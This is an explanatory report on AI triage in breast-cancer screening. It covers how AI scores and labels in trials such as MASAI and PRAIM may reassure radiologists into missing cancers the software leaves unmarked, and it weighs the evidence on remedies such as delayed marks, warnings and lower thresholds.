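When AI acts as a separate second reader, a service can withhold the AI's result from the first reader. In a sorting pathway, such as the third arm of EDITH, the AI's score determines how many people read the mammogram, and those people usually see the score. A low score on a cancer can therefore remove the second reader and reassure the remaining one.

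A woman might have a small tumour, partly hidden by dense tissue, on a mammogram that the AI scores 3 out of 10. Under ordinary double reading, two people would look at her mammogram. With AI sorting, it goes onto a list for single reading, and the radiologist who reads it knows that almost nobody on that list has cancer. If the radiologist judges it normal, no second reader can disagree, so the case never goes to arbitration and the woman gets a normal result.

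Losing the second reader may cause more missed cancers than the reassurance of a low AI score. In the Korean study of invasive cancers, radiologists had missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed. Suppose one reader misses 33 of 100 low-scored cancers and a second reader would catch half of those. Double reading would then miss about 17, compared with 33 for single reading. If the low score also lowers the remaining reader's detection by 7 percentage points, the size of the fall for unmarked cancers in Seattle, single reading would miss 40. The share caught by the second reader is a guess, and it would be smaller if both readers find the same cancers difficult.

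### How MASAI sorted its mammograms

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to report results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to a pathway that used Transpara. The trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describes how the pathway treated each score:

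| AI score | Risk band | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | The score |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | High | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |

The software also flagged the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk. Readers were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

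The score appeared in the worklist and on the image monitor, so readers knew it from the start. They turned on the marks only at the end of the reading. This order kept the marks, but not the score, from influencing their first look. The software never displayed marks on examinations scored 1–7, because the researchers wanted to limit distraction and false positives. Every cancer in those examinations was therefore unmarked.

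Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence readers. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. A later paper from the trial calls this a "beneficial bias".

Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group to read. The same radiologists therefore worked in both groups, although only those with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reading list.

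### More cancers found, and no clear change in interval cancers

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44.2%, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The interval-cancer results followed a year later, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The counts of interval cancers in this table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

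| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

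The trial mainly tested whether the AI pathway would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, known as the non-inferiority margin. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the pathway met the criterion for non-inferiority. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance.

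Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found 76 more cancers; there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so many of the remaining 65 would probably otherwise have been found at the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes earlier detection more likely to be useful, but 23 were in situ.

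### The cancers that MASAI's AI scored low

These totals show that the whole pathway performed well. They do not show how readers treated the cancers that the AI scored low, because gains at high scores could have outweighed losses at low ones. Lång and colleagues give a breakdown by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score 306 of them, and the rest divide as follows:

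| AI score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |

Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not changed. That is evidence against one kind of bias, in which readers recall healthy women because the AI has flagged them. But the false-positive rate is a poor measure of omission errors, because a reader who dismisses a low-scored cancer does not create a false positive. The team also warned that good results could lead readers to rely on AI too much over time.

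Whether six is a good result depends on how many of these cancers two readers would have found without the scores. Norwegian data allow a rough estimate. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women, and 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening (3.1%) had AI scores of 1–7. MASAI's control group had 203 screen-detected cancers at the time of the first report, and 3.1% of 203 is about six.

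That matches what the single readers found, so there is no sign of a large loss. But six is such a small number that, allowing for chance, the underlying figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 13. Single readers who saw the scores might therefore have missed half or more of these cancers without it showing in the comparison. The women also came from different countries.

A breakdown of interval cancers by AI score would help, since interval cancers include those that readers missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with the same version of Transpara that MASAI used. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rules. If the same proportion applied to the trial, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have had only one reader.

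Most of the lowest-scored interval cancers may have been impossible to find. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 19 of the 46 interval cancers had AI scores of 1–7, and reviewers saw no sign of cancer on 12 of those 19 examinations. The other seven were 15% of all the interval cancers. The same share of interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would be about 12 women whose cancer scored low but had left some visible sign, often a vague one. Chance alone could make the number of interval cancers in the trial's two groups differ by about 25, so the trial could not have detected a few extra misses among such women.

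Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team was running the AI on the control group's mammograms. This will allow a more direct comparison between low-scored examinations that one radiologist read with the score and those that two radiologists read without it. The comparison will measure the combined effect of removing a reader and showing the score, but not the effect of each alone. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

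In that analysis, invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram, was the only major type found less often in the AI group, with 31 cases compared with 40. The difference may well be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether AI gives these cancers low scores, but noted that an earlier retrospective study had not found this.

The increase in detection also grew, from 20% in the trial's first report to 29% in the full group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI as they saw its high scores confirmed. That trust could also make low scores more reassuring, but radiologists would get much less feedback on whether those scores were right, because women who aren't recalled have no further tests.

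Denmark's Capital Region already uses a similar pathway in routine screening. Radiologists there went from reading every mammogram twice to reading about 70% of them once, which cut their workload by a third, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The fall in false positives could mean that low scores reassured readers, but dropping a second reader also tends to reduce recalls. The study compared different women before and after the change, and the region raised its cut-off for single reading from a score of 5 to 7 partway through, according to *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography*.

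### PRAIM: a "normal" label and a late alert

The German PRAIM study kept both readers, so it comes closer to showing the effect of reassurance alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to read with a system called Vara MG.

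The software labelled the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. The alert gave the location of the suspicious area and a prompt to take a second look. The remaining two-fifths or so got neither a label nor an alert.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that chance could explain. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

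Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. But some radiologists may have passed a mammogram more quickly because they knew an alert would follow if the AI had marked it as suspicious. If so, they might have found a few of the 204 without the alert. The alert also cannot help when the software labels a mammogram that shows cancer as normal.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use AI, and they could see the label in the worklist before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because discussing a suspicious case was easier if colleagues had used the same software. This caused a serious problem, because the group read without AI contained more of the suspicious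 mammograms.

The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal. When they applied the same method to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, detection differed by only 0.8%, which suggests that the correction worked. Other differences may still remain between the mammograms that radiologists chose to read with AI and those they did not.

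### Faster reading of "normal" mammograms

Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds on those with no label and 99 seconds on those that could trigger an alert. The averages were 39 seconds for examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds for all others.

The label may have led readers to search less, but mammograms that software classes as normal are probably quicker to read anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times without AI, so they could not separate the two explanations. A shorter reading does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, but the Nottingham eye-tracking study linked missed cancers to slightly fewer fixations, which gives some reason for concern.

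PRAIM also ran the AI on mammograms that radiologists read without it, which allows a comparison of examinations with the same label:

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

In the AI group, radiologists found these cancers at little more than half the control group's rate. They found 20, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. This difference could mean that the label led them to overlook cancers.

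There are good reasons to doubt it. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and these raw figures lack the researchers' adjustments. A radiologist who opened a "normal" examination, noticed something odd and switched to the usual software for a better look would have moved a likely cancer into the control group. Reassured readers should also have recalled fewer women, but they recalled slightly more, although the AI group's raw recall rate was higher for all examinations too.

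However, in more than half of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, which would have weakened any effect of the label. Even if the whole gap were real, it would amount to about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 that followed the alerts.

### When almost nobody on the list has cancer

People searching for something rare tend to miss it more often. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, makes this point about mammography in an editorial quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*. Lång and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on the problem, *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe.

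Sorting makes cancer much rarer among low-scored mammograms and more common among high-scored ones. In MASAI's first report, readers found about one cancer per 5,000 examinations scored 1–7, compared with one per 14 scored 10. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read low-scored mammograms for about 100 hours for each cancer detected.

MASAI put single and double readings on separate worklists, and PRAIM's viewer could present "normal" examinations one after another for faster reading. A radiologist could therefore spend a whole session on mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer. An ordinary session includes the occasional obvious cancer, which gives the reader some practice at finding one.

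The rarity of cancer among low-scored mammograms could affect both search and judgment. A reader who has found nothing in hundreds of mammograms may stop looking sooner. A reader who notices something may also want stronger evidence before recalling the woman, and this caution is partly justified. At scores of 1–7, MASAI's radiologists recalled 43 women for each cancer they found, compared with two at a score of 10. About a quarter of the recalls among examinations scored 1–9 were for symptoms the women had reported, so not all of them came from doubtful mammograms. Even so, a reader who applied the same standard to low-scored mammograms as to high-scored ones would recall many healthy women.

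It is unclear how much sorting adds to the problem, because cancer is already rare in ordinary screening. Readers who expect six cancers per thousand may already be making most of the errors that rarity causes, in which case a fall to 0.2 per thousand would add few more. None of the screening studies here varied how common cancer was while keeping the mammograms the same.

The opposite effect should help readers on the high-scored list, which contains far more cancers. MASAI's readers found 208 cancers at a score of 10 and six at scores of 1–7. Finding one per cent more of the cancers scored 10 would offset missing a third of those scored 1–7. A programme could therefore find more cancers overall even if readers became much worse at finding the low-scored ones.

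### Leaving low-scored mammograms unread

A programme could leave mammograms with low AI scores unread if human reading finds so little in them. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, using 2,652 past examinations, 653 of them with cancer. Leaving scores of 1–5 unread would have cut the workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the examinations with cancer. Leaving only scores of 1 and 2 unread would have cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer.

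Later results from real screening populations look better. The table shows what share of examinations would have gone unread, and what share of the cancers found at screening would have been among them:

| Screening data | Left unread | Examinations | Screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 99,489 women | Scores 1–5 | 55% | 2.2% |
| Norway, 99,489 women | Scores 1–7 | 71% | 3.1% |
| MASAI, first report | Scores 1–7 | 76% | 2.5% |
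| PRAIM, AI group | Labelled normal | 59% | 1.2% |

The figures for tomosynthesis are similar. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which sorting could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

The first argument for no longer reading examinations labelled normal is the amount of work needed to find each cancer among them. PRAIM's radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations, or one in about 7,700. If two readers each take 39 seconds per examination, that is nearly 170 hours of reading per cancer. The radiologists also recalled 95 women for each cancer found. Services short of radiologists could use that time for more suspicious mammograms or assessment clinics.

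Another argument is that the remaining mammograms would contain a higher share of cancers, which might make readers more alert. Wolfe doubts that this would change much. If 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the examinations raises the share to only 0.8%. In MASAI, removing examinations with scores of 1–7 would have raised the rate of detected cancers more, from 0.6% to 2.6%, but more than 97% of the remaining women would still have had no detected cancer.

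Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran a similar strategy alongside ordinary double reading for 31,301 women. The AI excluded two-thirds of examinations from reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and the strategy found 15.2% more cancers than double reading.

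However, both strategies in these comparisons left low-risk mammograms unread and also gave radiologists AI help with the rest, and that help can account for the extra cancers found. A screening service could keep the AI help and still have radiologists read every mammogram. In PRAIM, this would have kept the 20 cancers from being missed, which is why detection was 17.6% higher with human reading of the low-risk mammograms and 16.7% higher without it.

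If England's screening programme left the same share of screen-detected cancers unread as in these studies (1.2% to 3.1%), about 230 to 600 women a year would get a normal result instead of a diagnosis. Some would develop symptoms before their next screening invitation, and the others would wait three years for it. Services would have to decide whether radiologists could prevent more harm by using the saved reading time elsewhere.

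Many more interval cancers would fall in the unread group. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 1.6% of screen-detected cancers but 24.3% of interval cancers had scores of 1–5. Readers had already missed these interval cancers, so dropping the human reading would not lose them, but it would remove any chance of finding the visible ones through better reading.

A service also loses less by dropping the human reading if low scores make radiologists careless, because careless readers catch fewer cancers. Dropping it would at least make the limits of the check clear. A woman whose mammogram got a 16-second look might reasonably assume that a radiologist had examined it with full care.

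Human readers also do work that a count of detected cancers doesn't measure. In MASAI, radiologists recalled some women because of a lump or other symptom the women had reported, even when the mammogram scored low. A service without human readers for low-scoring mammograms would need someone else to act on such reports. It would also have to settle who is responsible for a missed cancer. Lång and colleagues say the law and ethics of using AI as the sole reader are uncertain, and they kept the final decision with radiologists partly for that reason.

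Human readings are also one of the few early checks on the software. PRAIM's developers updated their AI models three times during the study. If an update caused the software to give cancers low scores, radiologists reading those mammograms might find some of the cancers within weeks. Without those readings, the first sign of the problem could be a rise in interval cancers months or years later.

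## Ways to reduce misses on unmarked cancers

A screening service that has people read every mammogram can still change when and how the software shows them its results. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on students. The changes that worked reduced misses more for wrongly marked cancers than for unmarked ones.

### Showing the marks after an unaided search

The FDA prescribed that radiologists using CAD first search the mammogram without it. Conti (2026) similarly recommends, in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, that radiologists form their own view before consulting AI. PRAIM's late alerts follow the same idea.

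In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) reports an experiment at the University of Warwick on when to show the aid's marks. Twenty students with no training in mammography each looked at 1,000 images in each of two sessions. One image in ten contained a cancer, which Kunar had pasted into a normal mammogram. Of the 100 images with cancer, the simulated aid marked the cancer correctly in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and left 20 unmarked. In one session the marks appeared with the image. In the other, students searched and answered first, then saw the image again with any marks and answered again.

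The students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were there from the start and 21% when the marks appeared after their first answer, with no significant change in false alarms. But only wrongly marked cancers showed a significant improvement. The difference on unmarked cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the miss rate on correctly marked ones rose from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that students who had already answered "no cancer" sometimes stuck to that answer when a correct mark appeared.

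Late marks would compare less favourably with early ones if the aid were better. The AI in the Korean study of invasive cancers marked 86% of them correctly, compared with 60% for the aid in this experiment. At 86%, five more misses per 100 correctly marked cancers would mean 43 more per 1,000 cancers. The miss rate on the 140 cancers without a correct mark would have to fall by about 31 percentage points to offset them. Kunar's figures imply an average fall of roughly 15 or 28 points on such cancers, depending on how she averaged the three types. Students using a current AI aid might therefore have missed slightly more cancers when the marks came late than when they came early.

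The second look also raises a doubt about the improvement itself. Students who could see the marks only after a first search still ended up missing fewer wrongly marked cancers than unmarked ones, although nothing distinguished the two until the marks appeared. Either some students answered "cancer" because of a mark in the wrong place, or some withdrew a correct answer because there were no marks. Kunar favours the first explanation. The second look lasted about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so the students were probably not searching again. They did not have to say where the cancer was, so an answer based on the wrong spot counted as a detection.

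Kunar cites some evidence that readers search less carefully when they know that marks will follow. In a 2019 eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, people covered less of the image before the marks appeared than when they expected none. Kunar argues that her own results suggest otherwise, but she had no session without marks. Her experiment can show that late marks led to fewer misses than early ones, but not whether they led to more misses than no marks.

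Showing the marks only after a first reading probably takes longer as well. According to Conti's review of the evidence, reading first and then consulting AI raises sensitivity but takes longer and can lower specificity, while having the marks available from the start improves both measures and shortens the reading. A service short of readers would therefore have a reason to show the marks from the start, which gives them more influence.

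### Letting readers ask for marks

In Kunar's other experiment, students gave a first answer and then chose whether to see the marks. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 17%. Again, the miss rate on unmarked cancers did not change significantly.

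The low uptake may be weak evidence about radiologists. About 14% of the students' responses took less than a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search, and Kunar discarded them. She told the students in the late-marks experiment to take their time, and such fast responses largely disappeared.

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, a Dutch experiment, tested a tool that showed CAD findings only where readers clicked on a spot that worried them. If CAD had found something there, the workstation outlined it and showed a score for how suspicious it was. Four screening radiologists and five other people with experience of reading mammograms read 120 cases with and without the tool. Forty of the cases had a cancer that the original screening had missed but that was visible in retrospect. Readers saw half the cases first with CAD and the other half first without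 it, so practice should not have favoured either condition.

Sensitivity, averaged over false-positive rates of up to 10%, rose significantly from 25.1% to 34.8%. The radiologists gained less (24.9% to 29.3%) than the others (25.2% to 39.2%), and one of the four did worse. The radiologists took about three seconds longer per case with the tool. In a later experiment comparing the two kinds of display, accuracy improved when readers could query a location but not when they saw ordinary prompts.

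This design should suit readers who worry about being misled by a clean image. The screen looks the same whether CAD has marked nothing or ten places, so readers cannot take a lack of marks as a reason to stop searching. However, a reader who clicks on a real cancer and gets no response receives false reassurance about that specific lesion. CAD had missed seven of the 40 cancers, and the paper does not report readers' performance on those seven separately. The tool may therefore keep readers from ending their search early without helping them judge the unmarked cancers they find, and it may even make that judgment worse.

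It also cannot serve CAD's original purpose of pointing out lesions that the reader has overlooked. In this experiment the effect was small. On average, people neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 cancer sites that CAD had found. The researchers suggest showing the most suspicious of the remaining marks at the end of the reading, which would recover some of these sites.

### Warnings and messages

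The Warwick laboratory tested warnings in 2023, again on people with no medical training. In the first experiment, 20 people read that the marks help to find cancers, and 20 others read that the marks could cause them to miss one. The two groups performed about equally well. The second experiment, with 40 new participants, used much blunter wording. One group read that the marks were accurate and should be used. The other read that people rely on the marks instead of searching properly, and that the marks are often wrong and should be ignored.

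This time the warned group missed fewer of the wrongly marked cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms where the aid had marked healthy tissue (p = 0.03). They were not significantly worse on correctly marked cancers, so they had apparently not ignored the marks altogether. But they were not significantly better on unmarked cancers (p = 0.45). Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancer in one in ten images, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

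The warning did nothing for unmarked cancers, probably because telling people that marks are often wrong gives them a reason to doubt marks but no particular reason to look harder at unmarked areas. A more relevant warning, which these experiments did not try, would give the share of cancers that the aid leaves unmarked. The experiments also had no group without a message, so some of the difference could have arisen because the encouragement made the other group rely more on the aid.

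Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a short message beside the image. Four groups totaling 152 students each looked at 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 cancer-free images.

| Group | Students | Message if the aid suspected cancer | Message if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
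| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The groups that saw a message on every image missed more cancers than those that saw one only on suspicious images (p = 0.007), while false alarms hardly differed. They also relied more on the aid, with a larger gap between their miss rates on unflagged and flagged cancers. Group 1 missed the fewest cancers overall. When the aid had not flagged an image, students were less willing to answer "cancer" if they saw an explicit all-clear than if they saw no message, which suggests that the all-clear affected their judgment.

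Group 2 missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. This result narrows the average gap between miss rates for flagged and unflagged cancers in the two groups that saw fewer messages, so it exaggerates how much less they relied on the aid. It cannot explain why those groups missed fewer cancers, because it added to their misses.

If radiologists respond in the same way, services should avoid telling them that the software has rated a mammogram clear. PRAIM labelled such mammograms "normal", and MASAI showed readers a score for every examination. Services would also have to mix low-scored mammograms with the others, because a separate worklist would give readers the same information as a label. This would probably lose some of the time that readers save on mammograms they know to be low risk.

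Patterson and Kunar also argue against giving unflagged mammograms to less experienced staff, an idea other researchers had proposed for automated systems in general. They reason that these staff would rely more on the aid and so be more likely to miss cancers it had not flagged. MASAI had already limited its single-reading list to experienced radiologists.

### Lowering the threshold

Another approach is to leave fewer cancers unmarked. In the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment, readers' sensitivity fell sharply on cancers the AI had missed. Taib and colleagues then advised vendors to choose algorithms and thresholds that minimise such misses, reasoning that readers can dismiss false marks, according to AuntMinnie. But they also said the number of marks should not rise, because the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

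For any one algorithm, these two pieces of advice conflict, because lowering the threshold never reduces the number of marks. Only a better algorithm can mark more cancers without marking more healthy tissue. *TRUST* (2026) describes one attempt to build such an algorithm for software that dismisses mammograms without a human reading. The method includes the dismissal criterion in training instead of setting a threshold afterward.

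Reading time may be the less serious limit. In the Californian study of Transpara, counting intermediate as well as elevated risk raised the share of examinations flagged from 14.0% to 41.8%. In England's programme, that increase would flag about 600,000 more women's mammograms a year. If both readers spent nine seconds longer on each of these women's mammograms, this would add about 3,000 hours of reading a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. This is probably an overestimate, because mammograms with many marks tend to be harder to read even without the marks.

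Extra recalls could matter more. In the 2008 study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recalled 7% of cancer-free women whose mammograms had a prompt and 2% of those whose mammograms had none. If the prompts alone caused this difference, 600,000 more prompts would lead to about 33,000 more recalls before arbitration, about half as many women as English services now refer each year. The true figure would be lower, because readers and software often react to the same suspicious features. In return, about a fifth of cancers would gain a prompt, although readers would have found many of those unaided.

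More false marks could also make readers miss more of the cancers that remain unmarked, as the American experiments by Zheng and Poller suggest. At the lower threshold, readers would have more reason to trust the absence of a mark, even in the few cases where the software had missed a cancer.

### Showing how reliable the software is

A missing mark can mean that the software scored the mammogram as clearly normal or that the score fell just short of the threshold. Readers could treat these cases differently if the software distinguished them. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that tries to do this, which Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. It sorts cases into three zones. In two, the AI's positive or negative prediction is considered reliable. In the third, the uncertain zone, the system advises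 radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

Mean sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in Hall's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. The comparison with unassisted reading, and Bahl's call for "larger reader studies", imply that the study included human readers, but Hall does not say how many readers or cases there were.

About a third of the cases that unassisted readers judged negative were cancer, so the test set must have contained a very high share of cancers. Sensitivity also rose by 33 points without a significant change in specificity or the area under the curve, which is strange. This could happen if the test was small or if different measures were calculated from different cases.

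The display could help with unmarked cancers in the uncertain zone, because the reader would no longer take a missing mark as an all-clear and would know to search as if working alone. But for cancers in the reliable-negative zone, it would give a stronger all-clear than a missing mark does, much like the "Cancer Absent" message that made Warwick's students more reliant on the aid. Hall does not say how many cancers fell into each zone, or how many of those in the reliable-negative zone the radiologists found.

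*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which AI decides the cases that are most clearly negative or most clearly positive. In its projections, which use scores from radiologists and Transpara, this arrangement can improve on radiologists alone even when the AI is no more accurate than they are. Projections cannot show how radiologists would behave once they knew which cases the AI had decided.

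An older display showed the software's confidence through the size of the prompt. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled 49 of 52 women whose cancers had a large mass prompt in the right place, compared with 17 of 24 with a small one. Readers may have responded to the prompt's size or to a more obvious tumour. Either way, prompt size cannot help readers find cancers that have no prompt. To help with those, the software would have to show its uncertainty about areas it left unmarked.

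### Local audits and training on the aid's misses

A software update can change which cancers go unmarked without any visible change on the screen. To check for this, a service could keep the mammograms of women with known cancers and run both the old and new versions on all of them. At the English detection rate, a service that screens 25,000 women a year finds about 225 cancers. If the old version failed to mark 10% of them and the new one 20%, the number without a correct mark would rise from about 22 to 45, which would be hard to overlook. A rise from 10% to 12% would be only four or five cancers, too few to establish a trend, but staff could still review the cancers that the old version marked and the new one did not.

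Such a set should include interval cancers that were visible in retrospect, since cancers that readers found may also be easier for software to find. The service should also keep the set from the vendor, who might otherwise train the next version on it. Counting how often the software marks ordinary mammograms is quicker and can reveal a changed threshold within weeks, but it cannot show whether the software is missing more cancers. Evidence is lacking that such audits lead readers to miss fewer cancers.

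Training has been proposed more often, but there is hardly more evidence that it works. Kunar suggests courses on cognitive biases and the effects of rarity, especially for newly qualified radiologists. Paola Clauser, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, asks for particular care in preparing residents. Conti describes a scheme in which senior residents present selected mistakes to junior ones, and also recommends simulation exercises. None of them reports a test of whether such training helps readers find cancers that AI has left unmarked.

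Gilbert and colleagues gave their readers two months of training in dismissing false prompts, which is almost the opposite of finding cancers that have no prompt. The readers later recalled 21 of the 85 women with wrongly marked cancers (25%), but only 8 of the 108 with unmarked ones (7%). Many of these cancers were probably invisible, and the study had no untrained group, so the figures cannot show whether the training helped or harmed.

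A training course could use cancers that the software failed to mark, like the avoidable misses in the Korean study, most of which were in dense tissue. Readers could practise on these cases with the software's output on screen and learn where the absence of a mark is least reassuring. But the practice set would need a far higher proportion of missed cancers than real screening has, so readers might start to recall too many healthy women with unmarked mammograms.

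They might also trust the aid less. Conti cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when the algorithm was better. A reader who had just studied 50 AI misses might pay less attention to correct marks. A proper test of the training would therefore have to measure how often readers recall women with marked cancers, women with unmarked cancers and healthy women.

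### Which remedies have the best evidence

| Remedy | Who took part | Effect on unmarked or unflagged cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Marks after an unaided search | 20 students | No significant change |
| Marks on request | 19 students in the analysis; 4 radiologists and 5 others | No significant change in students; not reported for the others |
| Strong warning | 79 people without medical training in the analysis | No significant change |
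| Message only on suspicious images | 152 students | Students more willing to answer "cancer" |
| Lower threshold | No test of readers at two thresholds | Fewer such cancers; effect on those left unknown |
| Reliability zones | Number not given | Not reported |
| Audits and training on AI misses | No test | Unknown |

Lowering the threshold for prompts is the best-supported option, because it directly reduces the number of unmarked cancers. It also produces more false alarms, but researchers have measured this trade-off on thousands of real examinations. It does not help readers find the cancers that still go unmarked.

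For unmarked cancers, avoiding explicit all-clears seems the most promising option, though the evidence comes from students viewing single images with pasted-in tumours. Showing marks on request has been tested with radiologists among the readers, but a favourable overall result could hide losses on the seven cancers that CAD missed. Showing marks after an unaided search is the most familiar remedy, and Kunar recommends it as the default for all clinics, but her data support it only for wrongly marked cancers.

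Radiologists would have to test these displays on enriched test sets, because live screening includes too few of the relevant cancers. At the rate in MASAI's low-scored group, a live trial would need about a million low-scored examinations to include 100 such cancers in each of two groups.
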